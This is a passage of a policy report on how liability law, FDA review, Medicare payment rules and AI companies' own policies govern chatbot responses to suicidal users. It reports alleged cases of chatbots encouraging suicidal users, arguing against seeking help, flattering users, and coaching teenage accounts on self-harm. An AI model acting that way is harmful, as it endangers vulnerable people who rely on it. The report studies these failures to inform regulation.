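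Families respond that nobody at the company meant to express anything in the message that harmed their relative. That argument goes too far if it means that the government could freely censor everything a chatbot writes. Their better argument comes from the 1988 case, in which the court stressed that the singer had not interacted with any particular listener or urged him on. A chatbot does interact with a particular user, often for hours, and can draw on what that user has just said about dying. Courts have also allowed liability for words that put identifiable people in danger. In 1975, California's supreme court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles.

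Some claims avoid the speech question almost entirely. For example, a complaint that OpenAI failed to check users' ages or alert a parent is about how the company ran its product, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". As a result, a user harmed by a stranger's post usually cannot sue the website. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*, but Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

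Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. ChatGPT's replies are new sentences from a model that OpenAI trained and instructed, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for them. A developer could argue that the model's sentences derive from text that other people wrote, and that the user's messages steer each reply. That defence is more plausible if a chatbot does little more than quote a web page.

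Claims about design can survive Section 230 even when other people wrote the content. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that the judge in the California social media cases held that Section 230 does not apply unless plaintiffs try to hold a company liable "for allowing that content to exist". Chatbot developers have a weaker Section 230 defense than those companies, and it will probably fail. No appeals court appears to have settled the question, and the plaintiffs themselves noted in their 2025 petition a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

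### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act by the person who died, so no one else was liable. California softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who negligently causes a mental condition can be liable if the condition produces an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person who died understood the act and could have refrained. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial cause of the death.

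This is a serious obstacle for the families. No one suggests that OpenAI intended to distress its users, and an uncontrollable impulse would be hard to prove from chat logs, particularly if they show weeks of planning. Outside *Tate*, the clearest exceptions cover people with a special duty of care, such as psychiatrists. In *Nally*, the California Supreme Court was reluctant to extend that duty to others.

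The families can answer that the old rule suits a defendant who injured someone and then had no further involvement with them. According to the complaints, ChatGPT was involved throughout and discussed the suicide itself. If the danger of a design is that it will encourage a suicidal user, then the user's suicide is the harm that makes the design dangerous, and it would be strange to treat it as an unrelated event. This is the better view, but to adopt it a California court would have to depart from *Tate* or distinguish it.

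Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot made a difference. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 81,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death after long use therefore proves little by itself. The important evidence is in the transcript, such as an exchange in which the user was hesitating and the chatbot argued against getting help.

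OpenAI's evidence of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts suggests that he might have died anyway. But a defendant is normally liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, and an existing illness doesn't excuse making things worse. California juries can also divide fault. If a jury put a family's losses at $10 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the person who died, the company would owe at most $6 million.

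### When FDA review blocks a lawsuit

The makers of some medical devices have another defence, which, unlike these, depends on the FDA. A 1976 federal law forbids states to impose device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court counts a jury's verdict against a maker as a state requirement, because the jury has found that the device's design was not good enough.

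Whether the law blocks a suit depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker component had reached the market through a 510(k) submission. The Court let the patient sue because the FDA had only found the component equivalent to an older one and had imposed no specific requirements on its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter had gone through the much stricter premarket approval, after which the maker needs the FDA's permission for design changes that affect safety. The Court blocked the claims. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval, compared with 20 on a 510(k).

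A patient can still sue over an approved device if its maker broke the FDA's requirements. For example, if a company won approval for a therapy chatbot and its supplier then changed the underlying model without the FDA's permission, patients could argue that the approval no longer covered the product that harmed them.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether De Novo review, the most likely route for the first therapy chatbot, blocks patients' suits against the maker. The maker would point out that the FDA assessed the device's safety directly, which it had not done in *Lohr*. A patient would reply that De Novo special controls are usually general, and that a requirement to supply clinical data does not specify how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user. The patient probably has the stronger argument, except where a control is specific. In 1997, because the FDA had specified what a tampon's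 warning must cover, a federal appeals court blocked a claim that the warning was inadequate. If the FDA similarly specified a chatbot's crisis warning, a family might be unable to argue that the warning should have been stronger, but could still sue over what the chatbot told their relative.

Rejoyn would get little protection from *Riegel* because it went through 510(k) clearance. ChatGPT gets none because the FDA has never reviewed it. A company that avoids medical claims to escape FDA review therefore also gives up this protection from lawsuits.

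### Do lawsuits make chatbots safer?

People who expect liability to improve crisis behaviour rely on four premises:

1. A company whose chatbot contributes to a death will probably have to pay.
2. It will pay more than a safer design would have cost.
3. It can tell which design would have avoided the payment.
4. That design also protects users.

The first premise is uncertain. The social media verdicts show that juries will hold technology companies responsible for harm to young people, and the *Garcia* defendants chose to settle. But a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, and the surviving cases move so slowly that OpenAI will have replaced GPT-4o several times before a jury rules on it. More than fifteen months after the Raines filed their suit, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold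 OpenAI responsible.

Courts can also order remedies other than damages, some of them much faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order protects her from this one user but does not change ChatGPT's design.

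Whether the second premise holds depends on the safeguard. Suppose OpenAI faces 50 suits, each with a 30% chance of a $10 million award. The expected cost is $150 million, which would easily justify another software filter. Human review would cost more. Checking the 1.6 million flags a week that remained after the second check in the earlier example would take about 6,700 full-time reviewers, or about $400 million a year at $60,000 each. On these figures, lawsuits give a company a financial reason to buy better software but not to hire reviewers, though punitive damages or lost customers could change that.

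Secret settlements weaken the third premise, because other developers don't know how much the *Garcia* defendants paid or which feature they most feared defending in court. Confidentiality can still help a grieving family, which gets compensation without a public trial. The 33 coordinated cases should eventually produce public rulings, but until then developers have only the complaints to go by. The Raines object to a rule that kept ChatGPT in the conversation, while Carrier's mother objects that it stopped suggesting the crisis line and told nobody. A cautious lawyer could address both complaints by having the chatbot repeat the referral and then end the conversation, which might lead to more deaths if the pessimistic rows of the table are right.

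The fourth premise has a further problem, because a company that looks for danger creates a record of what it knew. Families of people injured or killed in the British Columbia shooting have filed seven suits in federal court, accusing OpenAI of negligence for not telling the authorities about the account it had flagged (Michigan Public, 2026). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company whose systems flagged the danger cannot use the defence that it could not have known.

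Like the duty that Lior proposes, this could tempt developers to detect less. Switching detection off would break the crisis-protocol laws where they apply, and a jury might well find a chatbot defective for the sole reason that it cannot recognise a suicidal user. Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation, or avoiding human review, would be harder to catch. A law could make both less tempting by protecting companies from liability if they follow a defined procedure after a flag, but this would first require agreement on the procedure.

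Developers may also worry that improving a chatbot admits that the old version was defective. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. In federal court, Soelberg's estate generally could not use later improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective. California's state courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases, under a 1974 state supreme court decision about a truck's gearbox. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unchanged just to keep evidence from one jury, because every further injury could bring another lawsuit.

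## Reimbursement: what Medicare and insurers require before they pay

Insurers set conditions that a developer must meet before they pay, whereas fines and lawsuits come after something has gone wrong. One condition could be that the chatbot responds well in a crisis. For example, an insurer could refuse to pay for any therapy chatbot that has no human on call at night.

To earn that money in the United States, a digital treatment needs four things:

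- **A benefit category.** Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, can pay only for the kinds of care that Congress has listed, such as doctors' services. An app on a patient's own phone does not obviously belong to any of them.
- **A billing code**, which tells the payer what the clinician supplied.
- **Coverage criteria**, the payer's conditions for accepting that this patient needs this treatment.
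- **A price** that at least covers the cost of providing it.

FDA authorisation does not supply any of these by itself.

### Authorised but unpaid

Pear Therapeutics made reSET, the first app in the FDA's category for computerised therapy. The company won authorisation for two more apps and went public in 2021, valued at about $1.6 billion. Doctors wrote tens of thousands of prescriptions in 2022, but insurers paid for fewer than half of those that patients filled, and Medicare had no benefit category for the apps. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, saying they refused to pay for treatments that worked and saved money.

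Insurers had some grounds for refusing to pay. In 2020 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses the value of treatments, judged the evidence for Pear's reSET-O promising but inconclusive. The FDA decides whether a product is safe and effective enough to sell, but insurers also want to know whether it works better than the care they already cover, and at what cost. Pear's failure gave other developers one more reason to skip FDA review and sell wellness apps instead.

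### Medicare's codes for digital treatment

In January 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began paying for what it calls digital mental health treatment under three new billing codes.

| Code | What Medicare pays for |
|---|---|
| G0552 | The device itself and help with starting to use it, once per course of treatment |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes in a month that a clinician spends managing the patient's use of it |
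| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes in that month |

Medicare has no benefit category for these apps, so CMS treats them as supplies that go with a clinician's own services, like a dressing that a nurse applies during a visit. McDermott+'s *Back for seconds* explains that the device has to be "incident to or integral to" professional behavioural health care. The clinic buys the app from its maker and then bills Medicare. Medicare does not reimburse a patient who downloads an app without a clinician. The rules for video appointments do not apply either, because CMS does not count these services as telehealth, according to the Center for Connected Health Policy (2025).

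Only devices that the FDA has authorised in certain categories qualify for reimbursement. The original category was computerised therapy, which includes reSET and Rejoyn. No generative therapy chatbot has FDA authorisation, so none qualifies.

The clinician must order the device as part of a treatment plan. To bill G0553, they must also review the device's data and communicate with the patient at least once that month. These rules offer little protection in a crisis, because a clinician could look at the data on the 30th, find that the patient had reported suicidal thoughts on the 3rd, and still submit a valid claim. The codes do not require a device to send alerts, so Medicare can pay for Rejoyn, which cannot send any.

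The main problem for developers is the price Medicare pays for the device. CMS sets national rates for the clinician's time but not for the device itself. Mondaq reports that CMS lacked the information to set a device rate, so it left the pricing of the device code, G0552, to the regional contractors that process Medicare claims. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, complains that these contractors reject claims or pay far less than the devices cost. It wants national rates by 2028, based on clinics' invoices.

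The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, told CMS that paying $270 or less per device could reduce Medicare's net spending on anxiety and depression (PHTI, 2025). A clinic that bought an app for $500 and received $270 would lose $230 on every patient and soon stop prescribing it. Neither the $500 price nor the $270 payment depends on how the app handles a crisis.

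### What changed for 2026 and 2027

CMS revises Medicare's codes and prices every year in its physician fee schedule. For 2026, CMS extended the three digital codes to devices in the FDA's category for treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Sources disagree on whether Medicare also added codes in 2026 for digital tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle as part of mental health treatment, which could have brought some wellness apps into Medicare. The Maryland Health Care Commission lists the codes as new, but the law firm Hooper Lundy says CMS was still reviewing comments on separate payment for such tools. Hooper Lundy is probably right, since ATA Action was still asking CMS to clarify the scope of its digital codes the following August.

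CMS announced the final 2027 physician fee schedule on 4 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It almost certainly does not change the codes for digital mental health treatment, because ATA Action had complained that the proposed version did nothing for such treatment, and an agency normally cannot adopt a change without first inviting comment on it. Overall physician rates fall, but Ruder (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 physician fee schedule*, reports that the rule raises payment for psychiatric collaborative care, in which a primary care practice treats patients with a psychiatrist's advice.

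In July 2026, CMS also proposed a new payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) says the category covers algorithm-driven software that supports clinical decisions. That description would fit a classifier that flags suicidal messages for a therapist much better than a chatbot that delivers therapy. ATA Action asked CMS to clarify whether the category includes digital treatments.

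### ACCESS: paying for improvement

Medicare's digital codes pay for a device and a clinician's time. Since 5 July 2026, CMS has also been testing ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a scheme that pays for results and lets the provider choose the mix of people and software. It is due to run for ten years and covers several chronic conditions, with a behavioural health track for depression and anxiety.

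CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms until the end of 2027. For a new patient they work like this:

1. The patient must score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire or on the GAD-7, a seven-question equivalent for anxiety.
2. The provider can earn up to $180 for the first year. Medicare's share is $144. The patient owes the other $36, which the provider may waive.
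3. Medicare pays no more than half its share during the year and withholds the rest until the results are in.
4. The patient counts as a success if a depression score that began at 10 or more has fallen by at least 5 points, and an anxiety score that began at 10 or more has fallen by at least 4. A score that began below 10 must end below 10. The provider also has to submit the required questionnaires on time.
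5. If at least half of its patients succeed, the provider avoids any cut for poor results.

The payment for a follow-on year is at most $90. Becker's Behavioral Health's *'The economics just don't work'* reports criticism that these amounts are too low, and they leave little for human help in a crisis. Keeping one clinician on call around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $350,000 at $40 an hour. A provider with 1,000 new patients would earn at most $180,000. One with 50,000 could earn $9 million and spend about 4% of it on the same cover, though it would also have far more alerts to answer. The payment therefore favours very large providers, or those that rely on others to handle crises.

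CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* lists general safeguards, including a physician who oversees care quality, compliance with state licensing and FDA rules, and public reporting of results. Providers must also update the patient's primary care or referring clinician at important points in treatment, and CMS can remove a provider that fails on safety. The list does not specify how quickly a human must respond to a suicidal patient or what should happen if the patient refuses a crisis line.

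### Better scores, badly handled crises

The ninth question on the PHQ-9 asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and the answer contributes up to 3 of the 27 possible points. But ACCESS bases payment on the total score. If a patient's score on the first eight questions improves from 18 to 10 while the score on the ninth worsens from 0 to 2, the total falls from 18 to 12. That meets the depression target even though the patient has started reporting thoughts of death or self-harm.

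The same thing can happen across a whole provider. These figures are invented:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who meet the score targets | 490 (49%) | 620 (62%) |
| Suicidal crises during the year | 20 | 20 |
| Crises handled safely | 19 | 10 |
| Medicare's payment | Less than $144,000 | $144,000 |

Provider B mishandles half of its patients' crises and earns more. Crises are too rare to affect an average much, however badly a chatbot handles them. Even if all 20 of Provider B's patients in crisis had missed their targets, its success rate would have fallen by at most two percentage points.

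Two details of the scheme make this worse. CMS excludes patients who become ineligible during the year from the calculation. If that includes patients who die, as it presumably does, a suicide would not lower the provider's success rate. A provider can also report a patient's final scores up to 180 days early, and a later relapse does not cancel the success, although CMS still monitors the later scores.

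Referring a patient elsewhere can also cost a provider money. CMS reduces payment if too many patients receive certain substitute services from other providers. Those services include a psychiatric evaluation for the same condition, but not emergency visits. The threshold should leave room for occasional referrals, so one suicidal patient who needs an outside psychiatrist is unlikely to affect the payment. But a provider whose patients often need one might hesitate to refer them.

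Providers can also meet the score targets fairly easily by luck, because patients may improve without treatment. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by an average of 4.2 points in eight weeks, close to the 5 points that ACCESS requires over a much longer period. CMS may assign some applicants at random to a control group, which should show whether the scheme works overall, but it does not adjust each provider's payment for the control group's improvement.

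Symptom scores can still be a good measure of treatment, and a chatbot that relieves depression in thousands of people may well prevent some crises. But the scores don't measure how the chatbot responds to crises that still occur.

### TEMPO and Limbic

ACCESS requires its providers to follow FDA rules, which would normally keep out a therapy chatbot without authorisation. The FDA therefore launched a linked pilot, TEMPO, in which it can use enforcement discretion to waive some requirements, including authorisation before sale. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets these main conditions:

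- The maker is based in the United States, and patients use the device alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- The device does not present a "potential for serious risk" to patients.
- The agency's waiver applies only to use within ACCESS.
- The FDA expects the maker to apply for authorisation eventually, using the data that it collects during the pilot.

The FDA also looks for a plan to reduce the risks to patients. A crisis procedure would appear in that plan. The agency looks for interim reports too, perhaps every six months, that include harmful events. CMS allows ACCESS providers to use a device in line with the plan its maker has discussed with the FDA. Providers must tell patients that the device is part of a pilot.

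The FDA plans to choose about ten makers for each of four clinical areas. By 21 August 2026 it had chosen four, two of them in mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Those two are SonderMind, which is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication, and Limbic, whose product Unpacked uses generative AI to deliver the therapy itself.

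Unpacked telephones patients at scheduled times, and an AI voice leads a 20-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. It works on a landline, which suits older patients. To use it, patients must be in ACCESS and have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic set up its own medical group to enrol as a Medicare provider and waives the patient's share of the cost.

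A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, and can take over. For crises, the published account mentions only "real-time safety alerts", without giving a response time or explaining who answers if the clinician is busy. Scheduled calls have one advantage over a chatbot available all night, because Limbic can have clinicians on duty whenever patients are talking to its software. A patient who becomes suicidal between calls would need some other route to help.

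The payment limits how closely anyone can monitor the calls. Assuming a course of twelve sessions, each patient would have four hours of conversation. Paying a clinician $60 an hour to listen live would cost $240, but Limbic can receive at most $144 because it waives the patient's share. Reading transcripts four times as fast would cost $60, but it would be too late for someone who needed help during the call. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the use of new technology to cut costs is "almost baked into the payment rate". Reliance on automated alerts is almost built into the rate too.

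The FDA presumably chose Limbic, despite its advisers' caution in 2025, because a clinician supervises the treatment. The agency would hardly have considered unsupervised treatment of significant depression free of serious risk. How much the clinician reduces that risk depends on how well the software's alerts work. The pilot may provide the first good evidence on this, but only if Limbic counts the crises its software missed as well as those it flagged.

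State law still applies, so the Illinois Act would probably stop Limbic from offering Unpacked to the adult in Illinois even if they were in ACCESS.

ATA Action also objects that ACCESS pays the same whether or not the maker has paid for FDA authorisation. Until TEMPO ends, a company that has already paid for a trial competes at the same price with one that has not. After that, in theory, only authorised products will be on the market again.

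### What payers ask about the crisis itself

Other insurers mostly apply the same criteria as Medicare. Private insurers usually require that a treatment be medically necessary and backed by good evidence, and many have classed prescription apps as investigational and so do not pay for them. Highmark, an insurer based in Pittsburgh, was an early exception, adopting a policy for covering FDA-authorised apps in 2022. Coverage under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, varies by state. Massachusetts agreed to cover reSET and reSET-O the same year. Such criteria concern the diagnosis, the prescription and the evidence of benefit. Insurers mostly leave an app's behaviour in a crisis to the FDA's review of the device's hazards.

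Payers are much more specific about crises when people provide the care:

- The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits many private health plans, expects them to measure whether patients in an emergency that is not life-threatening can get behavioural health care within six hours.
- To receive extra federal Medicaid money for mobile crisis teams, a state must have them available 24 hours a day and include a professional who can assess the patient.
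- Medicare pays clinicians to write a safety plan with a suicidal patient, and to make follow-up calls after a crisis visit to an emergency department. CMS introduced both codes in the same year as the digital ones.

Payers know how to write a crisis standard and could apply one to software. Medicare's safety-planning code gives clinics a modest reason to want crisis alerts from software, because a clinician who hears about a crisis in time can bill for the safety planning that follows. The clinician must do that work personally, so there is no extra payment when a chatbot helps a patient write the same plan.

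Employers have the most freedom. They can buy a wellness app for their staff without waiting for the FDA or a billing code, and they can set their own contract terms, including a maximum time for a human to respond. These contracts are rarely public. Employers often tie part of the fee to how many staff use the product or how much those staff improve, and these targets have the same weakness as the ACCESS scores.

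Paying directly for well-handled crises would be difficult because each provider has so few crises. A provider that has 20 a year and misses 10% of them on average would miss none about one year in eight, and might earn a bonus that year through luck. Cutting payment for each recorded crisis would be worse, since a provider could protect its income by detecting fewer. A payer would do better to require things it can check every year, such as a staffed response line and a time limit. To find missed cases, it could review real conversations and have actors play patients, two ideas from the FDA's discussion paper.

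Such a standard could spread quickly if CMS adopted it, because the agency offers other insurers its ACCESS billing codes, contract template and reporting system so they can run matching programs. Insurers that did so now would copy outcome measures that do not include crisis response.

### Germany's approach

In 2020, Germany addressed the problem that ruined Pear by requiring its public health insurers to pay for any app on a government list, the DiGA directory. They must pay when a doctor prescribes the app or when they approve it themselves for a patient with the right diagnosis. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which apps go on the list. A maker with promising but incomplete evidence can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, and receive payment while it completes a study.

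The German system resembles TEMPO and ACCESS combined, but developers can be much surer of their income. They set their own price for the first year and then negotiate with insurers. Insurers have objected to paying high prices for apps that have not yet proved a benefit, and a 2024 law makes part of the price depend on results.

To stay on the list, the maker must show a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive care. An app for depression can do this with symptom scores. For safety, the institute relies largely on the app's European certification as a medical device. Germany pays far more reliably than the United States does, but in both countries payers assess benefit and leave how the app behaves in a crisis mainly to device regulation.

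### Chatbots that do not need the money

Payers can influence only companies that want their money. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT through subscriptions and advertising, and companion apps also sell subscriptions. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, more than ACCESS pays for treating a new patient's depression, and the company does not have to employ a physician, collect questionnaires or wait a year for half of the money. Even a generous Medicare rate would not persuade many of these companies to accept its conditions.

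Medicare's conditions matter more to a company like Limbic, which has built its service around them. A developer that sold both clinical and consumer products could use the same detection software in each, but someone would have to answer the consumer product's alerts, and no insurer would pay for that.

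## Voluntary policies of the AI companies

OpenAI does not need Medicare payments, and the crisis-protocol laws require little of ChatGPT beyond a referral. OpenAI itself wrote the most detailed rules on how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal user. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI also have their own rules. No regulator approved these policies, and each company can change its own at any time.

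### What the five companies promise

The most detailed rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the 27 October 2025 version, a model must not encourage or enable self-harm. If a user hints that everyone would be better off without them, the model must take this as seriously as an open statement of suicidal thoughts. It should acknowledge the user's feelings and offer crisis resources, but not diagnose or recommend treatment. It should also "never change or quit the conversation". The Raines criticize that last instruction in their complaint, and OpenAI kept it in the October version, published two months after they sued.

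OpenAI gives its ban on enabling self-harm the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it. The instruction to stay in the conversation ranks much lower, so a company that puts an OpenAI model in its own app can tell the model to give a hotline number and stop.

Anthropic's protocol is shorter. The company trains Claude to respond with empathy, remain supportive and encourage contact with professionals and trusted people. It also has internal procedures for cases that users or outsiders report, but it does not describe what they lead to. Some Claude models can end a conversation, a feature that Anthropic created in case the models have welfare worth protecting. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* describes the feature as an extreme measure for rare cases. Anthropic told the models not to use it when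 a user may be at imminent risk of self-harm.

Google's policy focuses on referring users to crisis hotlines. In *An update on our mental health work*, Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced a card that lets a Gemini user call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch. Once the card appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. A referral is useful only if somebody answers, so the $30 million Google is giving hotlines over three years also matters.

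Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) mostly covers teenagers. Meta AI directs them to helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. Character.AI has published the least about what its characters should tell a suicidal user. Its guidelines prohibit self-harm content, and the company promised a pop-up that directs users to a lifeline. When Futurism tested the app, the pop-up rarely appeared, even in explicit conversations about suicide.

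| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Instructions for suicide or self-harm | Content that promotes or facilitates either | Validation of urges to self-harm | Sensitive requests from teenagers | Self-harm content |
| **Asks about safety** | Not specified | Tests look for clarifying questions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
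| **Refers** | Local helplines | Banner with local helplines | One-touch card that stays visible | Helplines; a trusted adult | Lifeline pop-up |
| **Stays in the conversation** | Never changes or quits it | Remains supportive | Not specified | Avoids an abrupt end with teenagers | Not specified |
| **Minors** | Stricter rules for ages 13 to 17 | Not allowed on Claude.ai | No companion-like persona | Stricter content setting | No open-ended chat |
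| **Alerts others** | Linked parent, or an adult's chosen contact | None stated | None stated | Supervising parent | None stated |
| **Emergency services** | Urges the user to call | None stated | None stated | Building direct contact | None stated |

The companies' policies are weakest on having chatbots ask users questions. Saltz and Leibowicz describe "Question, Persuade, Refer", a method that some crisis hotlines use and ordinary people can learn. It starts with direct questions, such as whether the person has a plan. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who talks of killing themselves contains sympathy and two hotlines but no question. Anthropic comes closest to this approach, because its tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions.

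Two of the policies also cover psychosis, which the state laws mostly leave out. Under the Model Spec, if a user is stressed because they believe newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the stress without agreeing with the belief. Google has trained Gemini to make the same distinction between what a user experiences and what is true.

### How a written rule becomes behaviour

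A specification has no effect until a company trains a model on it by rewarding replies that follow it. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety rules so they can apply the rules while working out an answer. Anthropic defines a good reply partly through people's ratings and partly through examples based on its own idea of Claude's character. It also publishes Claude's system prompt, which contains further guidance, so anyone can see when that guidance changes.

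Clinicians review the chatbots' replies, but each AI company decides how to use their feedback. Meta asked more than 75 specialists in teenage mental health to review its chatbot's answers to hundreds of prompts. It is using their feedback to make the chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid shutting the conversation down too abruptly. OpenAI can consult a network of more than 260 doctors in 60 countries.

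Classifiers determine when much of a company's policy applies, and the companies publish far less about the classifiers than about the policies. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. It promised to adjust the thresholds but did not publish them. A company can therefore apply its policy to fewer people by changing the thresholds, without changing the published policy.

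### Age checks and parents

Rules for minors work only if the company knows who is a minor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage rules and lets adults prove their age. The teenage rules require extra care with subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Age prediction cannot identify a teenager's parents, so alerts depend on a parent having linked their account to the teenager's.

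Anthropic excludes minors from Claude.ai. Users must confirm that they are 18, a classifier flags anyone who mentions being younger, and staff disable the account if they confirm that the user is a minor. This reduces Anthropic's legal exposure, but a suicidal sixteen-year-old who loses an account may turn to another chatbot.

Character.AI combined both approaches. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Before the ban took effect, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories with characters. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company checks ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks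 Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work. The ban removes the conversations in which a teenager might disclose a crisis, but it does not improve how the characters respond to adults.

Meta has changed its chatbot policies for teenagers more than once. In the summer of 2025, its chatbots could discuss self-harm with teenagers. Meta then blocked them from doing so, according to NDTV's *Meta To Block AI Chatbots From Talking About Suicide, Self Harm*. That October it announced controls that would let parents turn off its AI characters, block particular ones and see the topics their children discussed, though not the full chats (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version. By July it was telling parents when their child's chat with its main assistant suggested a risk of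 suicide.

Those alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026. A dedicated AI system flags chats, including ones with subtle references to self-harm, and a person reviews each flag. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway.

### When the policies changed

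Most of the main changes came soon after a lawsuit, a leak or a question from a regulator.

| Date | Change | Company's stated reason | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta stops chatbots discussing suicide with teenagers | It was learning how young people use them | A leaked policy and a critical study |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Parents want more insight into teenagers' use | The Raines' suit in August |
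| October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban for minors | News reports and questions from regulators | A year of lawsuits |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for under-18s | Teenagers have different developmental needs | Seven suits in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Few people still chose it | Suits that blamed GPT-4o |
| April 2026 | Google adds the one-touch card | A quicker route to support | A suit over Gemini in March |
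| May 2026 | OpenAI adds Trusted Contact | Social connection protects against suicide | A dozen suits grouped in California |
| July 2026 | Meta alerts parents about AI chats | Parents should know about possible distress | Verdicts against social media companies in March |

Tech Edition's *Meta introduces new AI safeguards to protect teens from harmful conversations* describes the events behind the first change. Reuters had revealed an internal policy that allowed "sensual" chats with minors, which Meta called an error, and *The Washington Post* had reported a study in which Meta AI coached teenage accounts on self-harm. Similarly, Meta was a defendant in two trials when it announced Instagram's alerts about repeated searches for suicide terms in February (Ortutay, 2026).

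Google's card came about a month after the suit over Gemini, but the timing alone does not prove that the suit prompted it, and the company may well have started designing it earlier. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* discusses the announcement alongside the lawsuits but does not show that they led to it. The role of outside pressure is clearer at Character.AI because the company itself cited regulators, though Futurism pointed out that the company's announcement left out the lawsuits.

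### The retirement of GPT-4o

Most of the early suits against OpenAI involve GPT-4o, and its retirement shows how hard it can be to withdraw a product that people have grown attached to. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. The Raines sued OpenAI about three weeks after the replacement.

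OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the qualities people liked. It did not give safety as the main reason. OpenAI had kept selling access to the model for six months because some customers wanted it, even though it knew the model tended to flatter and agree with people. No court had ordered the removal, which applied to every ChatGPT user at once, a reach that no state could have achieved.

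### The adult in Illinois, under two policies

Suppose the adult in Illinois who has a plan to end their life writes to ChatGPT. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should acknowledge the person's feelings, refuse to give dangerous information and urge them to get immediate help. If they decline to call for help, it should keep talking with them. The policy does not clearly require it to ask about the plan or repeat the referral. If the person has set up a trusted contact, a reviewer may decide to notify that contact. OpenAI does not promise to call anyone else. In a Model Spec example about a prowler, a reply in which the assistant says it is contacting the police counts as "overstepping".

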